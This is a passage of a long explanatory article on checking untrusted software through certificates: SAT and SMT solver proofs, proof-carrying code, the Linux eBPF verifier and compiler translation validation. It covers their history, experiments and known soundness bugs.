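The rules of an annual contest, the SAT Competition, did much to spread these proofs. In 2011 it had a separate track for certified "unsatisfiable" answers. By 2013 several such tracks required proofs. The organisers accepted more than one format, but every entrant chose one based on RUP, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). In 2014 the organisers accepted only DRAT, which ruled out an older family of formats in which a solver spells out how each clause follows from earlier ones. Entrants had shown no interest in those formats because the proofs are too complicated to produce and take up too much space. By 2020 all entrants in the Main track had to supply proofs, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020).

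Under SAT Competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver that gives one wrong answer or one wrong certificate is disqualified and can't win any award. The penalty is lighter for a proof that takes too long to check. In 2024 the organisers counted the problem as unsolved, according to *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 there were 26 solvers in the sequential track and 400 problems, and entrants chose among several verified checkers. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives each solver 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem. The winner solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe.

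There doesn't seem to be a count of wrong answers before and after the rule, so its effect on the solvers themselves is uncertain. Its effect on the results is clearer, because a solver used to get credit for a wrong "unsatisfiable" that nobody noticed, and in the Main track it no longer can unless a checker is also wrong. The rule also makes bugs much easier to find. Programmers no longer need a second solver that happens to find a solution, because the checker identifies the first step that fails, even when the final answer is correct.

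A related contest, the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, shows how negative answers are tested without proofs. Its solvers handle constraints that are sums, such as x + y + z ≥ 2. PB Competition's *PB'25 competition* (2025) warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer in those results "is not reliable", because the organisers' only test is whether another solver found a solution. The organisers disqualified six of the 67 solver versions entered in 2025, though not necessarily for wrong answers.

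### Terabytes of proof

Writing a proof takes little extra time, but storing it can take a lot of disk space and checking it can take a long time. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, a few competition runs in 2014 produced more than 100 gigabytes each and filled the local disks, so the organisers added a compact binary version of DRAT.

Mathematicians have used solvers to produce much larger proofs. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not 7,825. Their solver took about two days on 800 processor cores to show the impossibility, and the DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes long. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. In 2018 Heule showed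 that five colours are enough for the numbers up to 160, but not 161, if no a, b and a + b may all share a colour. That proof took up two petabytes, ten times as much, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

Nobody can read such a proof. Nor can anyone read the 17 million lines of Lean that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports in an AI-assisted proof of that hypothesis. People can read the formula, or at least the program that generates it, and they have to, because a checker can't verify that the formula expresses the mathematical question. For the problem with squares, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp closed this gap by proving in a proof assistant that the formula matches the problem and that its shortcuts are valid.

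Checking a DRAT proof often takes longer than solving the problem, as Pollitt, Fleury and Biere noted in *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL* (2023). They changed CaDiCaL, a leading solver, to write LRAT directly. The solver can record the hints with little extra work as it uses each clause, which removes the need to search for them afterwards. Checking then took less time than solving. Proofs in some other formats take longer to check. In 2026 the PB Competition gave most solvers one hour to solve a problem and its checkers five hours to check the proof, which could be up to 100 gigabytes long.

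A single proof is harder to produce when a solver runs on many processors, because it has to combine the work of processes that constantly exchange clauses. In 2024, Dominik Schreiber avoided the combined proof by giving each solving process its own small trusted checker, which tests every new clause immediately and signs it cryptographically. When another process receives the clause, its checker verifies the signature instead of the derivation. On up to 2,432 cores, the median overhead was at most 42%. In *TACAS'26* (2026), his group, SAtRes, announced an extension to incremental solving, where the user repeatedly adds clauses and runs the solver again.

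This method leaves no proof for others to check later, so outsiders have to trust that the checkers ran and that the signing key stayed secret. It also reduces performance somewhat. In the 2026 contest SAtRes entered its parallel solver, Mallob, both with and without live checking. The unchecked version won the 32-core track with 300 problems solved, while the checked version was significantly weaker. The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so checking accounts for only part of the difference. The parallel tracks don't require proofs of "unsatisfiable", so the most powerful SAT solver in the contest set its records with uncertified answers.

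### The techniques that solvers left out

Some of the most powerful techniques are hard to express in DRAT, and under the Main-track rule a solver can't use a technique it can't log. Developers therefore switched off or left out methods for counting, for equations about odd and even sums, and for exploiting symmetry. In theory, DRAT can express all of these by adding new variables, but the translation can be so long that it cancels the benefit.

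Counting makes the difference easy to see. Suppose three pigeons need separate holes and there are only two. For larger versions, with n + 1 pigeons and n holes, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that step-by-step proofs with clauses grow exponentially unless they introduce new variables. Arithmetic is much quicker. Let p, q and r each be 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in the first hole and 0 if it isn't. No two pigeons may share the hole, so

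p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2p + 2q + 2r ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives p + q + r ≤ 1½, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same holds for the second hole, so the two holes hold at most two pigeons. But each of the three pigeons needs a place, so the total must be at least 3. The odd-set cover for matchings relies on the same rounding step.

VeriPB, a format and checker that Jakob Nordström's group and others developed, uses this kind of arithmetic. Every clause can also be written as an inequality ("a or not b" becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1), so a solver can still log its ordinary steps.

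A proof needs more than arithmetic to justify steps that use symmetry. In two-colouring, swapping red and blue turns any solution into another one, so a solver may require vertex a to be red and search only half the possibilities. This constraint doesn't follow from the problem, but VeriPB lets the solver add it if the solver also names a change, here the swap, that turns any solution violating the constraint into one that satisfies it. With many symmetries, repairing one violation may cause another. VeriPB therefore has a second rule, which accepts a repair in several stages if each stage moves the solution further down a fixed order. A finite problem has finitely many solutions, so the repairs must end. The PB Competition (2026) documentation calls these two rules redundance-based and dominance-based strengthening.

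In *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022), Bogaerts, Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström showed that solvers could use these rules to log symmetry breaking in full generality, and that the proofs could be checked efficiently. They also tried the method on problems outside SAT, such as finding the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another.

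The SAT Competition now accepts VeriPB proofs. The winner of its 2026 Main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds and breaks symmetries. That track requires proofs, so the winner must have been able to log the symmetry breaking behind its "unsatisfiable" answers, which would have been very difficult ten years earlier.

The richer format needs a more complicated checker, but as with dpr-trim, most of the complexity stays outside the trusted part. A guide from the SAT Competition (2026) describes how VeriPB first translates the solver's proof into a more restricted form, which CakePB, a formally verified program, then checks. The latest VeriPB is a complete rewrite with a new version of the format, according to the PB Competition (2026) rules. Because CakePB checks the translation, a mistake in the new code should at worst lead it to reject a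 valid proof.

### Solvers for richer logics

Many questions about programs concern whole numbers, arrays or text, which are clumsy to translate into true-or-false variables. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handle such data directly. They combine a SAT solver with specialised procedures for each kind of data, called a theory. Many software verification tools rely on Z3 and cvc5, two of the most widely used SMT solvers.

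Proofs are harder to standardise for SMT solvers. One propagation test covers everything a SAT solver learns in its main search, but an SMT solver needs separate proof rules for each theory and for hundreds of small rewriting steps, such as replacing x + 0 by x. Some SMT solvers have been able to write proofs since the 2000s, but their formats differ, and a proof may include steps that the checker must accept without checking. No rule like the SAT Competition's has required SMT solvers to produce proofs. SMT-COMP (2026), the main contest for these solvers, has five tracks, including one for checking "satisfiable" answers but none for proofs of "unsatisfiable".

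Testers keep finding wrong answers from SMT solvers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) swapped operators in existing test formulas, for example replacing "less than" with "equals". In a year they found 819 developer-confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. In 184 of these cases, the solver's verdict was wrong.

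A more recent case was a bug in cvc5's procedure for finite fields, the wrap-around arithmetic that succinct proofs use. The software company TBTL found it while testing a tool that looks for errors in programs for such proofs, and describes it in *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*. The shortest formula that triggers the bug contains a single equation, 2x + y = 4. It has solutions such as x = 2 and y = 0, but cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable".

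The procedure looks for sums of the form y + 2x, because programmers often write a number as a sum of bits. If x and y are bits, the sum is at most 3, so it can't equal 4. But cvc5 ruled out 4 before checking that x and y were bits, and here they could be any numbers in the field. The bug could therefore have led cvc5 to approve a program whose author had forgotten to restrict a value to 0 or 1, because cvc5 would have assumed the missing restriction.

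A proof in small steps would have exposed the error, since no valid derivation leads from 2x + y = 4 to a contradiction. Without such a proof, TBTL's tool and others built on the same procedure had to trust cvc5's answer. On 27 February 2026, the developers accepted a fix that moved six lines of code so that the test for bits came first.

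## Can code carry a proof that it is safe to run?

The solvers described so far return an answer, which does no harm while the user checks it. But an untrusted party may supply a program that the recipient wants to run, such as an extension to a browser or an operating system. By the time the recipient checks what the program did, it might already have overwritten their data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier send a formal proof of safety with the program. They called the combination proof-carrying code.

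They were thinking of extensions to the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and devices. Code that runs inside the kernel is fast, but one stray write can crash the machine. A digital signature would show the recipient where the code came from, but not whether it is safe. A few months later, Necula added in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make mistakes and may act maliciously.

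### Turning code into a condition

The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which is the specification in this scheme. The policy includes a precondition, which states what the recipient promises will be true when it starts the program. It also includes a set of proof rules and a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns any program into a logical condition which, if true, implies that the program is safe.

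The supplier runs the generator on its code, proves the resulting condition and attaches the proof. The recipient runs the generator again on the code it received, so the supplier can't substitute a condition that is easier to prove. If the proof is valid for that condition, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further tests.

For example, a packet filter is a small program that looks at each packet arriving from a network and decides whether an application wants it. Suppose a filter should accept only packets addressed to low port numbers, whose first byte is 0. The port number comes after a header of variable length, and the last four bits of byte 14 give that length in units of four bytes. For a packet of n bytes, numbered from 0, the filter does the following:

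1. Read byte 14 and call it b.
2. Set i to 4 · (b mod 16) + 16, the position of the port number.
3. If i ≥ n, reject the packet and stop.
4. Read byte i and call it c.
5. Accept the packet if c = 0, and otherwise reject it.

The policy in this simplified example allows a filter to read byte k only if 0 ≤ k < n. The precondition is n ≥ 64, because no packet on this kind of network is shorter.

The generator works backwards. Step 5 reads no memory, so it adds nothing. Step 4 requires 0 ≤ i < n. The filter reaches step 4 only if it passes the test in step 3, so the requirement becomes "if i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n". Step 2 replaces i with its formula. Step 1 adds the requirement 0 ≤ 14 < n, and since the packet could contain anything, b may be any byte. The final condition is that, for every n ≥ 64 and every b from 0 to 255,

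0 ≤ 14 < n, and if 4 · (b mod 16) + 16 < n, then 0 ≤ 4 · (b mod 16) + 16 < n.

The proof is short. The first part holds because 14 is less than 64 and n is at least 64. The second part holds because the sum can't be negative and the "if" condition already gives the upper limit.

To justify the generator, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary processor that tests every memory access and gets stuck if a test fails. They prove that if a program's condition has a proof and the precondition holds, the program never gets stuck. The real processor makes no such tests, but since none of them would fail, the program behaves the same way on both.

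### Altering the code or the proof

Suppose an attacker deletes step 3 from the filter. The generator now produces the requirement 0 ≤ i < n without an "if". This requirement is false for some packets, because b mod 16 can be 15, which makes i equal to 76, and a 64-byte packet has no byte 76. The old proof doesn't prove the new requirement, and if the rules are sound, no valid proof of a false requirement exists.

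If the attacker alters the proof instead, it will usually contain an invalid step or prove some other condition, and the checker will reject it. The attacker can also alter both the code and the proof so that they match, but then the new code is safe too. Necula and Lee therefore call the scheme tamper-proof.

The attacker can still change which packets the filter accepts. A filter that accepts packets with c = 1 reads the same bytes as before, so the attacker can easily supply a valid proof for it. The application would then receive the wrong packets, even though the filter would obey the policy. The proof only covers safety as the policy defines it, and this policy doesn't specify which packets the filter should accept.

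### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so no filter could run forever.

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
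| all packets of the internet protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets, a common type of IP packet, for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The program that checked them was about five pages of C. It could be this small because Necula and Lee wrote proofs in LF, a notation in which checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover they called "admittedly a toy". The prover sometimes got stuck until the programmer added another fact about arithmetic.

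They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster than the usual method, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted each filter one instruction at a time and tested memory accesses as it went. They were also about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts tests into the machine code, and faster than filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language.

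Checking a proof takes time at the start, so the TCP filter had to process 1,200 packets before it overtook BPF, 10,500 before it overtook Modula-3 and 28,000 before it overtook fault isolation. At the network's average of 1,000 packets per second, the longest of these took 28 seconds.

The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative, because both versions used the same hand-written code. The other comparisons partly measure the difference between good assembly code and interpreted or compiler-generated code. Fault isolation also enforced a weaker rule in this test, since it allowed a filter to read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory even if the packet was shorter. Necula and Lee thought the more important advantage of proofs was that they could enforce rules about more than memory, such as a rule that a program must release every lock it takes.

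### Loops, compilers and smaller proofs

Working backwards is straightforward only if the code has no loops. For each loop, the supplier has to add an invariant, which is a statement that holds every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. The generator then splits the code at these points and treats each piece as a separate program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariants, because if one is false, the supplier can't prove all the conditions.

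Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to automating proofs for ordinary code.

A compiler can often supply the invariants. If the source language is type-safe, the compiler can take a fact from the types, such as that a variable holds a list of integers, and record it in the machine code. Necula used this kind of invariant for a hand-written function that adds up a list. Each time round the loop, one register holds the rest of the list and another holds an integer. In 1998 Necula and Lee presented Touchstone, which compiled a type-safe subset of C and produced a safety proof for the result. Special J, from Cedilla Systems, did the same for Java programs on Intel processors. These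 certifying compilers prove that their output is safe, but not that it means the same as the source.

The proofs could still be too large. Necula and S. P. Rahul found that the supplier could leave out nearly everything except the choices between rules. The checker searches for the proof itself by trying the rules in a fixed order, and when several fit, it reads the next few bits of the certificate to learn which to use. If four rules fit, two bits are enough, and if only one fits, none are needed. A wrong bit leads to a dead end, and the checker rejects the code. Wu, Appel and Stump report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that these certificates are about an eighth the size of the machine code. Another system used the idea to make its proofs at least 70 times smaller, and the largest ones almost 700 times smaller.

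### A false rule in Special J

A recipient had to trust more than the five pages of C. A bug in the generator could produce the wrong condition, and a valid proof of the wrong condition would not show that the code was safe. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives the length of Cedilla's generator as 23,000 lines of C. The proof rules also had to be correct, and designers had proved such rules on paper, often for a simplified version of the system.

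One of the rules in Special J was false. Christopher League, who explained the error at his thesis defence, writes in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (2002) that it had gone undetected for more than three years.

The rule concerned method calls. A Java object contains a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To run a method on an object x, compiled code finds the method in x's table and passes x to it. League (2003), in *Typed compilation of objects*, explains that the object passed must be x itself or belong to exactly the same class, because the method relies on how that class arranges its data. Special J's rules used the classes declared in the source program, but an object may belong to a more specialised class than the declared one. The rules therefore allowed code to take a method from x's table and run it on a different object y with the same declared class.

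In League's example, the first field of x is a pointer to an array, and x's method writes 42 into that array. The first field of y is an ordinary integer. When the method runs on y, it treats the integer as an address and writes there. By choosing the integer, an attacker can control where in memory the method writes.

The compiler would normally pass the right object, which may be why nobody noticed the error for so long. But a hostile supplier could have written machine code by hand that passed the wrong one, and even a bug-free proof checker would have accepted it because each step followed the rules.

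League's own compiler avoided special rules for Java by expressing objects in general type theory, which has well-understood soundness proofs. Its checker was about 1,000 lines long, but it worked on an intermediate form of the program, so a recipient still had to trust the steps from that form to machine code.

### Starting from the foundations of logic

Andrew Appel and his colleagues at Princeton removed both the generator and the typing rules from the trusted computing base. In their foundational version, the recipient trusts only general logic, some axioms of arithmetic, a description of the processor and the safety policy. A supplier that wants to use a typing rule has to prove it as a theorem and send that proof too, a requirement that Special J's false rule would have failed.

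The description of the processor states how each instruction changes the registers r and the memory m. An instruction that loads a value into register i from the address r(j) + c leads to a new state (r′, m′) in which

r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), all other registers and the memory are unchanged, and r(j) + c is a readable address.

The last requirement comes from the policy. A real processor would carry out a forbidden load, but in this description the load has no next state. Safety then needs only one definition. If ↦ means one step of the processor and ↦* means any number of steps, a state (r, m) is safe if

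for every (r′, m′) with (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′), there is some (r″, m″) with (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″).

A program is safe if it starts in a safe state no matter where it is loaded in memory. The description of the processor doesn't have to be complete, because any instruction it leaves out counts as illegal. This may inconvenience compiler writers but can't make the system unsound.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, reports a trusted computing base of fewer than 2,700 lines, an order of magnitude smaller than in other proof-carrying systems. Wu and colleagues later combined small certificates with machine-checked proofs that the rules are sound, which they say no earlier design had done.

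The supplier's work became much harder. The first logical model of types could not handle records that a program changes after creating them, as ordinary programs constantly do. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* dates the project from 1999 to 2005 and lists eight doctoral theses, one of them on a side project. The paper that brings the work together came out in 2010. The finished system compiled Standard ML, a type-safe language used mainly in research, and proved that the output was memory-safe on one type of processor. The mathematical methods have lasted better than the system, and later program verification tools, such as Iris and VST, build on them.

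Even this small base depends on the hardware matching its description. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed Java's checks and filled memory with carefully arranged data, then heated the memory chips until a bit flipped. A single flipped bit in the program's data let it take control about 70% of the time. They noted that the same attack would work against proof-carrying code.

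### Why the full scheme stayed in the laboratory

Necula and Lee considered automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to proof-carrying code. They warned that proofs could grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially in long series of tests without loops, and expected digital signatures to be faster to check and much faster to produce than proofs. Wu and colleagues named huge proofs and untrustworthy rules as the field's two problems. League argued that certifying compilers had to support object-oriented languages to be viable, but that earlier work had mostly dealt with functional languages and safe subsets of C.

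Researchers later solved each of these problems, at least partly. For example, *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes building type preservation into a large compiler that still optimised extensively. Technical difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why so few companies used the scheme.

No one seems to have studied their reasons, but the packet-filter experiment suggests one. Without a proof, a program often needed only a few extra checks while it ran, and removing them made the filters about 25% faster. For that gain, suppliers would have needed new compilers, and somebody would have had to write and maintain a formal policy for each type of processor. The supplier would have done most of the work for a benefit that went mostly to the recipient. Proofs could also guarantee more than memory safety,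 but that required policies about locks or resources that few people were asking for. Of these factors, AI systems could most change the effort of writing proofs.

### Typed bytecode

A simpler form of the idea did become common. Java programs usually ship as bytecode, a compact code for a virtual processor, and a verifier checks the types before the program runs. In *Java bytecode verification*, Leroy calls this step crucial to the security of web applets and smart cards.

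Bytecode is difficult to verify where two paths through a program meet. A variable may hold an integer on one path and an object on the other, so the verifier has to work out what it can still assume afterwards. If the program has loops, the verifier may have to go over the same code several times. Sun's KVM, a version of Java for small devices, required the bytecode to include the types at these points. The verifier then only has to check that every path agrees with the supplied types, and it rejects the program if they are wrong. Standard Java later adopted the same method.

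The supplied types are a certificate and serve the same purpose as loop invariants. Necula's textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, treats the Java and .NET verifiers as one extreme of the scheme and Appel's foundational version as its most general form.

WebAssembly, which browsers use to run code compiled from languages such as C, was designed to be checked quickly. Each block and loop declares the types of the values it takes and produces, and jumps can go only to the start or end of an enclosing block. A validator can therefore check the code in one pass. Neither Java's verifier nor WebAssembly's proves that every array index or memory address is within bounds. Their runtime systems enforce those limits while the program runs, which adds the overhead that Necula and Lee wanted to avoid.

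Typed bytecode also needs a sound checker. In *A Type System for Java Bytecode Subroutines*, Stata and Abadi called existing descriptions of Java's verifier inadequate for something so important to security, and proposed precise typing rules instead. After the bytecode passes the checker, a compiler usually turns it into machine code, and a bug in that compiler can still make that code unsafe.

### Linux checks the code without a proof

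The packet filter that Necula and Lee's code outperformed has since grown into eBPF ("extended BPF"), which lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for networking, security and monitoring. Linux compiles most of these programs to machine code, so they run fast. It doesn't require them to come with a proof of safety, so its verifier has to work out the whole case for each program's safety without help.

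The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks which values each register could hold. It must establish that the program ends, performs no illegal operations and accesses memory safely. According to Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024), the verifier should reject unsafe programs, accept safe ones, and do both quickly. These goals conflict. Exact tracking takes too long, so the verifier approximates, and each approximation can lead it to reject a safe program or make a mistake.

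Some of the mistakes have been soundness errors. For example, the verifier might wrongly calculate that a register always holds 0, when an attacker can make it hold 1. If the program multiplies the register by 1,000 and adds the result to a valid address, the verifier treats the address as unchanged, but the program can write 1,000 bytes away, inside the operating-system kernel. Researchers at Rutgers built a tool that tries to prove the verifier's value-tracking rules correct. If the proof fails, the tool generates a program that demonstrates the error. They ran it on 16 versions of the Linux kernel, and others have used it to correct unsound rules.

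*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the verifier has become a liability because it is complex and developed piece by piece. The paper also points to helper functions, ready-made routines in the operating-system kernel that eBPF programs may call. Developers use them to get around the verifier's limits, but some are unsafe, and calling them bypasses the verifier's guarantees. A proposed alternative, Rex, replaces the separate verifier with the safety rules of the Rust programming language and some checks at run time.

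Even a sound verifier would enforce only its own policy. Researchers have found ten open-source eBPF programs that pass verification but leak information. These programs send records to programs outside the operating-system kernel, and the records include data left over from earlier events, such as file paths that identify users.

### Proofs return to the operating-system kernel

The verifier also rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite by trial and error until they pass. *Prove It to the Kernel*, a 2025 paper by Hao Sun of ETH Zurich and colleagues, presents a way to use proofs to get such programs accepted. Sun (2025) explains the design in *bpf*, a message to the Linux developers, and asks for comments on the first 17 changes to the code.

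One of Sun's examples begins with a 32-bit number that could be anything. The program copies its top bit into all 32 positions, so the result is either 0 or −1. It then keeps only the bits that are 1 in both this result and −134, which gives either 0 or −134. The code that follows runs only if the result is −136, so it can never run. But the verifier tracks each bit separately and does not record that all 32 are copies of the same bit. It therefore treats −136 as possible, checks the unreachable code, and rejects the program because that code reads a register that was never set.

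Under the new system, when the verifier gets stuck, it pauses and writes the exact calculation as a formula. It sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the operating-system kernel, and that program passes it to the solver cvc5. In the example, cvc5 reports that no value of the original number gives −136 and returns a proof of 715 steps (about 17 kilobytes). A checker inside the kernel goes through the steps, and the verifier drops the impossible path and continues. If cvc5 had a bug like the one in its finite-field procedure, the worst result should be a proof that the checker rejects.

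According to Sun, the system accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected, or 79%. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. That is slow compared with the packet filters of 1996, but checking happens only when a program is loaded. The checker has 50 rules and about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines. Sun had described the approach as lazy in a 2024 conference abstract, meaning that the existing analysis does as much as it can and a proof is needed only when the analysis is too imprecise to continue.

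These proofs make the verifier more precise but don't repair its soundness errors. Linux still relies on the old analysis everywhere else, and the trusted computing base grows to include the new checker and the code that writes the formulas, which has the same role as Cedilla's generator. The first set of changes alone affects about 1,400 lines of the verifier. Sun tested the checker on programs and on proofs from cvc5, and automatic tools found no memory errors, but this is weaker evidence than the formal verification behind a checker like cake_lpr. Only privileged users can use the proposed version, which limits who could exploit a mistake.

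*VEP* (2025) is closer to the original scheme. Programmers annotate their C code, a first verifier proves it correct, and a compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, where a small proof checker examines them again. This gives programmers more freedom than the Linux verifier does, but they once more have to explain why their code is safe.

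## Can a compiler be trusted by checking each thing it compiles?

The certifying compilers Touchstone and Special J proved that their machine code was safe, but not that it kept the meaning of the source program. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking that the meaning is preserved. After each run of the compiler, which is the untrusted solver here, a checker called a validator tries to prove that the output is a correct translation of the source.

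The alternative was to verify the compiler itself. Pnueli and colleagues objected that even a minor change would then require redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler.

Their first example was a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. One small SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number. For the inputs 3 and 5 it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. All three of its statements apply at the same instant, whereas the C version runs one instruction at a time in a loop. Partway through a pass of the loop, the C version may have read a 3 but not yet updated its output, a state that never occurs in the SIGNAL program.

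The validator therefore compares the two programs at one fixed point in each pass through the loop. It proves that they agree at the start, and that if they agree before a pass, they also agree after it. It can find the right point automatically because this compiler always produces loops of the same form. Pnueli and colleagues also split the validator into an analyser, which searches for a proof or a counterexample, and a much simpler proof checker, which makes the final decision.

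### Why equality is too strict

Validators usually prove refinement. A target program refines a source program if, for every input, everything the target might do is something the source allows:

behaviours of the target on x ⊆ behaviours of the source on x, for every x.

If the source allows only one behaviour for each input, the target must behave the same way. But programming languages don't specify every result. In C, dividing by zero is undefined, so the program may do anything. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr compare a function that returns x/y with one that returns 8888 when y is 0 and x/y otherwise. The second refines the first, because 8888 is as acceptable as any other result of dividing by zero, but the first doesn't refine the second, which must return 8888 when y is 0.

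Compilers routinely narrow such choices. C guarantees the sum of two ordinary integers only if it falls within a range that may be as small as −32,767 to 32,767. The compiler's internal language usually extends this range to about two billion in each direction, and the processor gives a definite result even beyond that. Each step is a refinement, so the final program also refines the original. A validator that required equality would reject these correct translations.

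### Replacing "x + 1 > x" with "true"

Suppose x is a signed 8-bit integer, which can hold any whole number from −128 to 127, and a compiler replaces the test "x + 1 > x" with "true". The validator uses an SMT solver to check whether any x gives the original test a defined result other than "true".

If integers in the language wrap around, 127 + 1 is −128. The original test is then false at x = 127, because −128 is not greater than 127. The solver returns 127 as a counterexample, and the validator rejects the change.

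If overflow is undefined in the language, the original program may do anything when x is 127, including return "true". For the other 255 values, x + 1 is greater than x. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, and the validator accepts the change it rejected before.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Intel compiler, GCC and LLVM all replaced such tests with "true", although they also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest. C permits both, so a validator would accept both. It would also have accepted a more harmful change described in the paper, because that translation was correct by the rules of C. After a routine clean-up of the code of Google's Native Client, which runs untrusted programs, one expression shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. C leaves the result of such a shift undefined, and on that basis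 the compiler removed a security check that the programmers wanted.

### Working out what the compiler did

A validator needs an argument that each change the compiler makes is correct. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator that works out this argument without help from the compiler. It compares a program before and after each pass of GCC, a widely used C compiler. A pass is one round of changes, such as removing repeated calculations.

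For example, a loop might calculate g · i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplication is slower than addition, so the compiler instead keeps a running total r, which starts at 3 and grows by g each time. The validator has to find that r = g · i + 3 at the start of every pass. It can then check that this stays true when i grows by 1 and r grows by g, by confirming that g · (i + 1) + 3 = (g · i + 3) + g.

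To find such equations, Necula's validator matches up the branches of the two versions. It then runs both on symbols instead of numbers and solves the equations that must hold for their function calls, results and memory to agree. The validator has to follow the same rules as the compiler. In this example, the loop also writes to an array, and the argument fails if one of those writes is outside the array and changes g. GCC assumes this won't happen, so the validator has to assume it too.

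Necula tested the validator on GCC's own source code and on the Linux kernel, which together contain more than 8,500 functions. Checking took about four times as long as the pass being checked. The larger problem was false alarms, where the validator failed to justify a correct change. These were very rare for some passes but affected about 10% of the functions for others. Necula also tested the validator on two programs that an older version of GCC was known to compile wrongly. It detected both errors, but it also raised three false alarms on one of the programs, which was only 100 lines long.

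The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a typical GCC pass. Necula concluded that a compiler team would have the resources to build one, but that it had to raise fewer false alarms before anyone would use it.

### Asking the compiler for a proof

A validator is less likely to raise false alarms if the compiler supplies information about its changes. In 1999, Martin Rinard and Darko Marinov proposed "credible compilation", in which the compiler supplies a complete proof of each change and the validator only checks it. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the proof. But someone has to modify the compiler to produce the proofs.

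*Crellvm* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) added proof generation to two major optimisations in LLVM, a compiler framework for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. The additions were short, at 213 and 440 lines. The checker follows the original and optimised programs line by line. For example, if the original sets x to a + 1 and later sets y to x + 2, the compiler may replace the second step with y = a + 3. The proof records that x = a + 1 still holds at that point and which rule of arithmetic to apply.

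Kang and colleagues compiled millions of lines of C and found four previously unknown bugs that had been in LLVM for seven or eight years. One concerned a variable that has no value on the first pass through a loop and is 42 on every later pass. LLVM treated it as having no value on every pass. The benchmark that exposed the bug never used the variable's value, so its output was correct and testing the output could not have revealed the bug. The proof still failed, because the compiler's reasoning was wrong.

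Kang and colleagues also proved their checker correct in Rocq, then called Coq, and found several bugs in it in the process. One was a false rule copied from LLVM, which said that computing a constant expression early is always safe. But a constant expression can contain a division by zero. If the original program never reaches that division, computing it early introduces an error. Like the false rule in Special J, this one would have let the checker accept wrong code.

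### Proving the validator correct

A verified validator has a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a translation, the target program refines the source. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in Rocq, uses such validators in places, though most of its passes have ordinary correctness proofs that cover every input.

In register allocation, the compiler decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers. Finding a good allocation requires a complicated search, but an incorrect one is fairly easy to recognise. For instance, if the program still needs both x and y, the compiler must not let one overwrite the other in the same register. CompCert therefore leaves the search to unproved code and checks the result with code that has been proved correct. If the allocation is wrong, compilation fails, which is inconvenient but doesn't produce a wrong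 program.

Verified validators tend to cover one kind of optimisation each. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Alive2* that general validators are harder to verify.

### What random testing found in compilers

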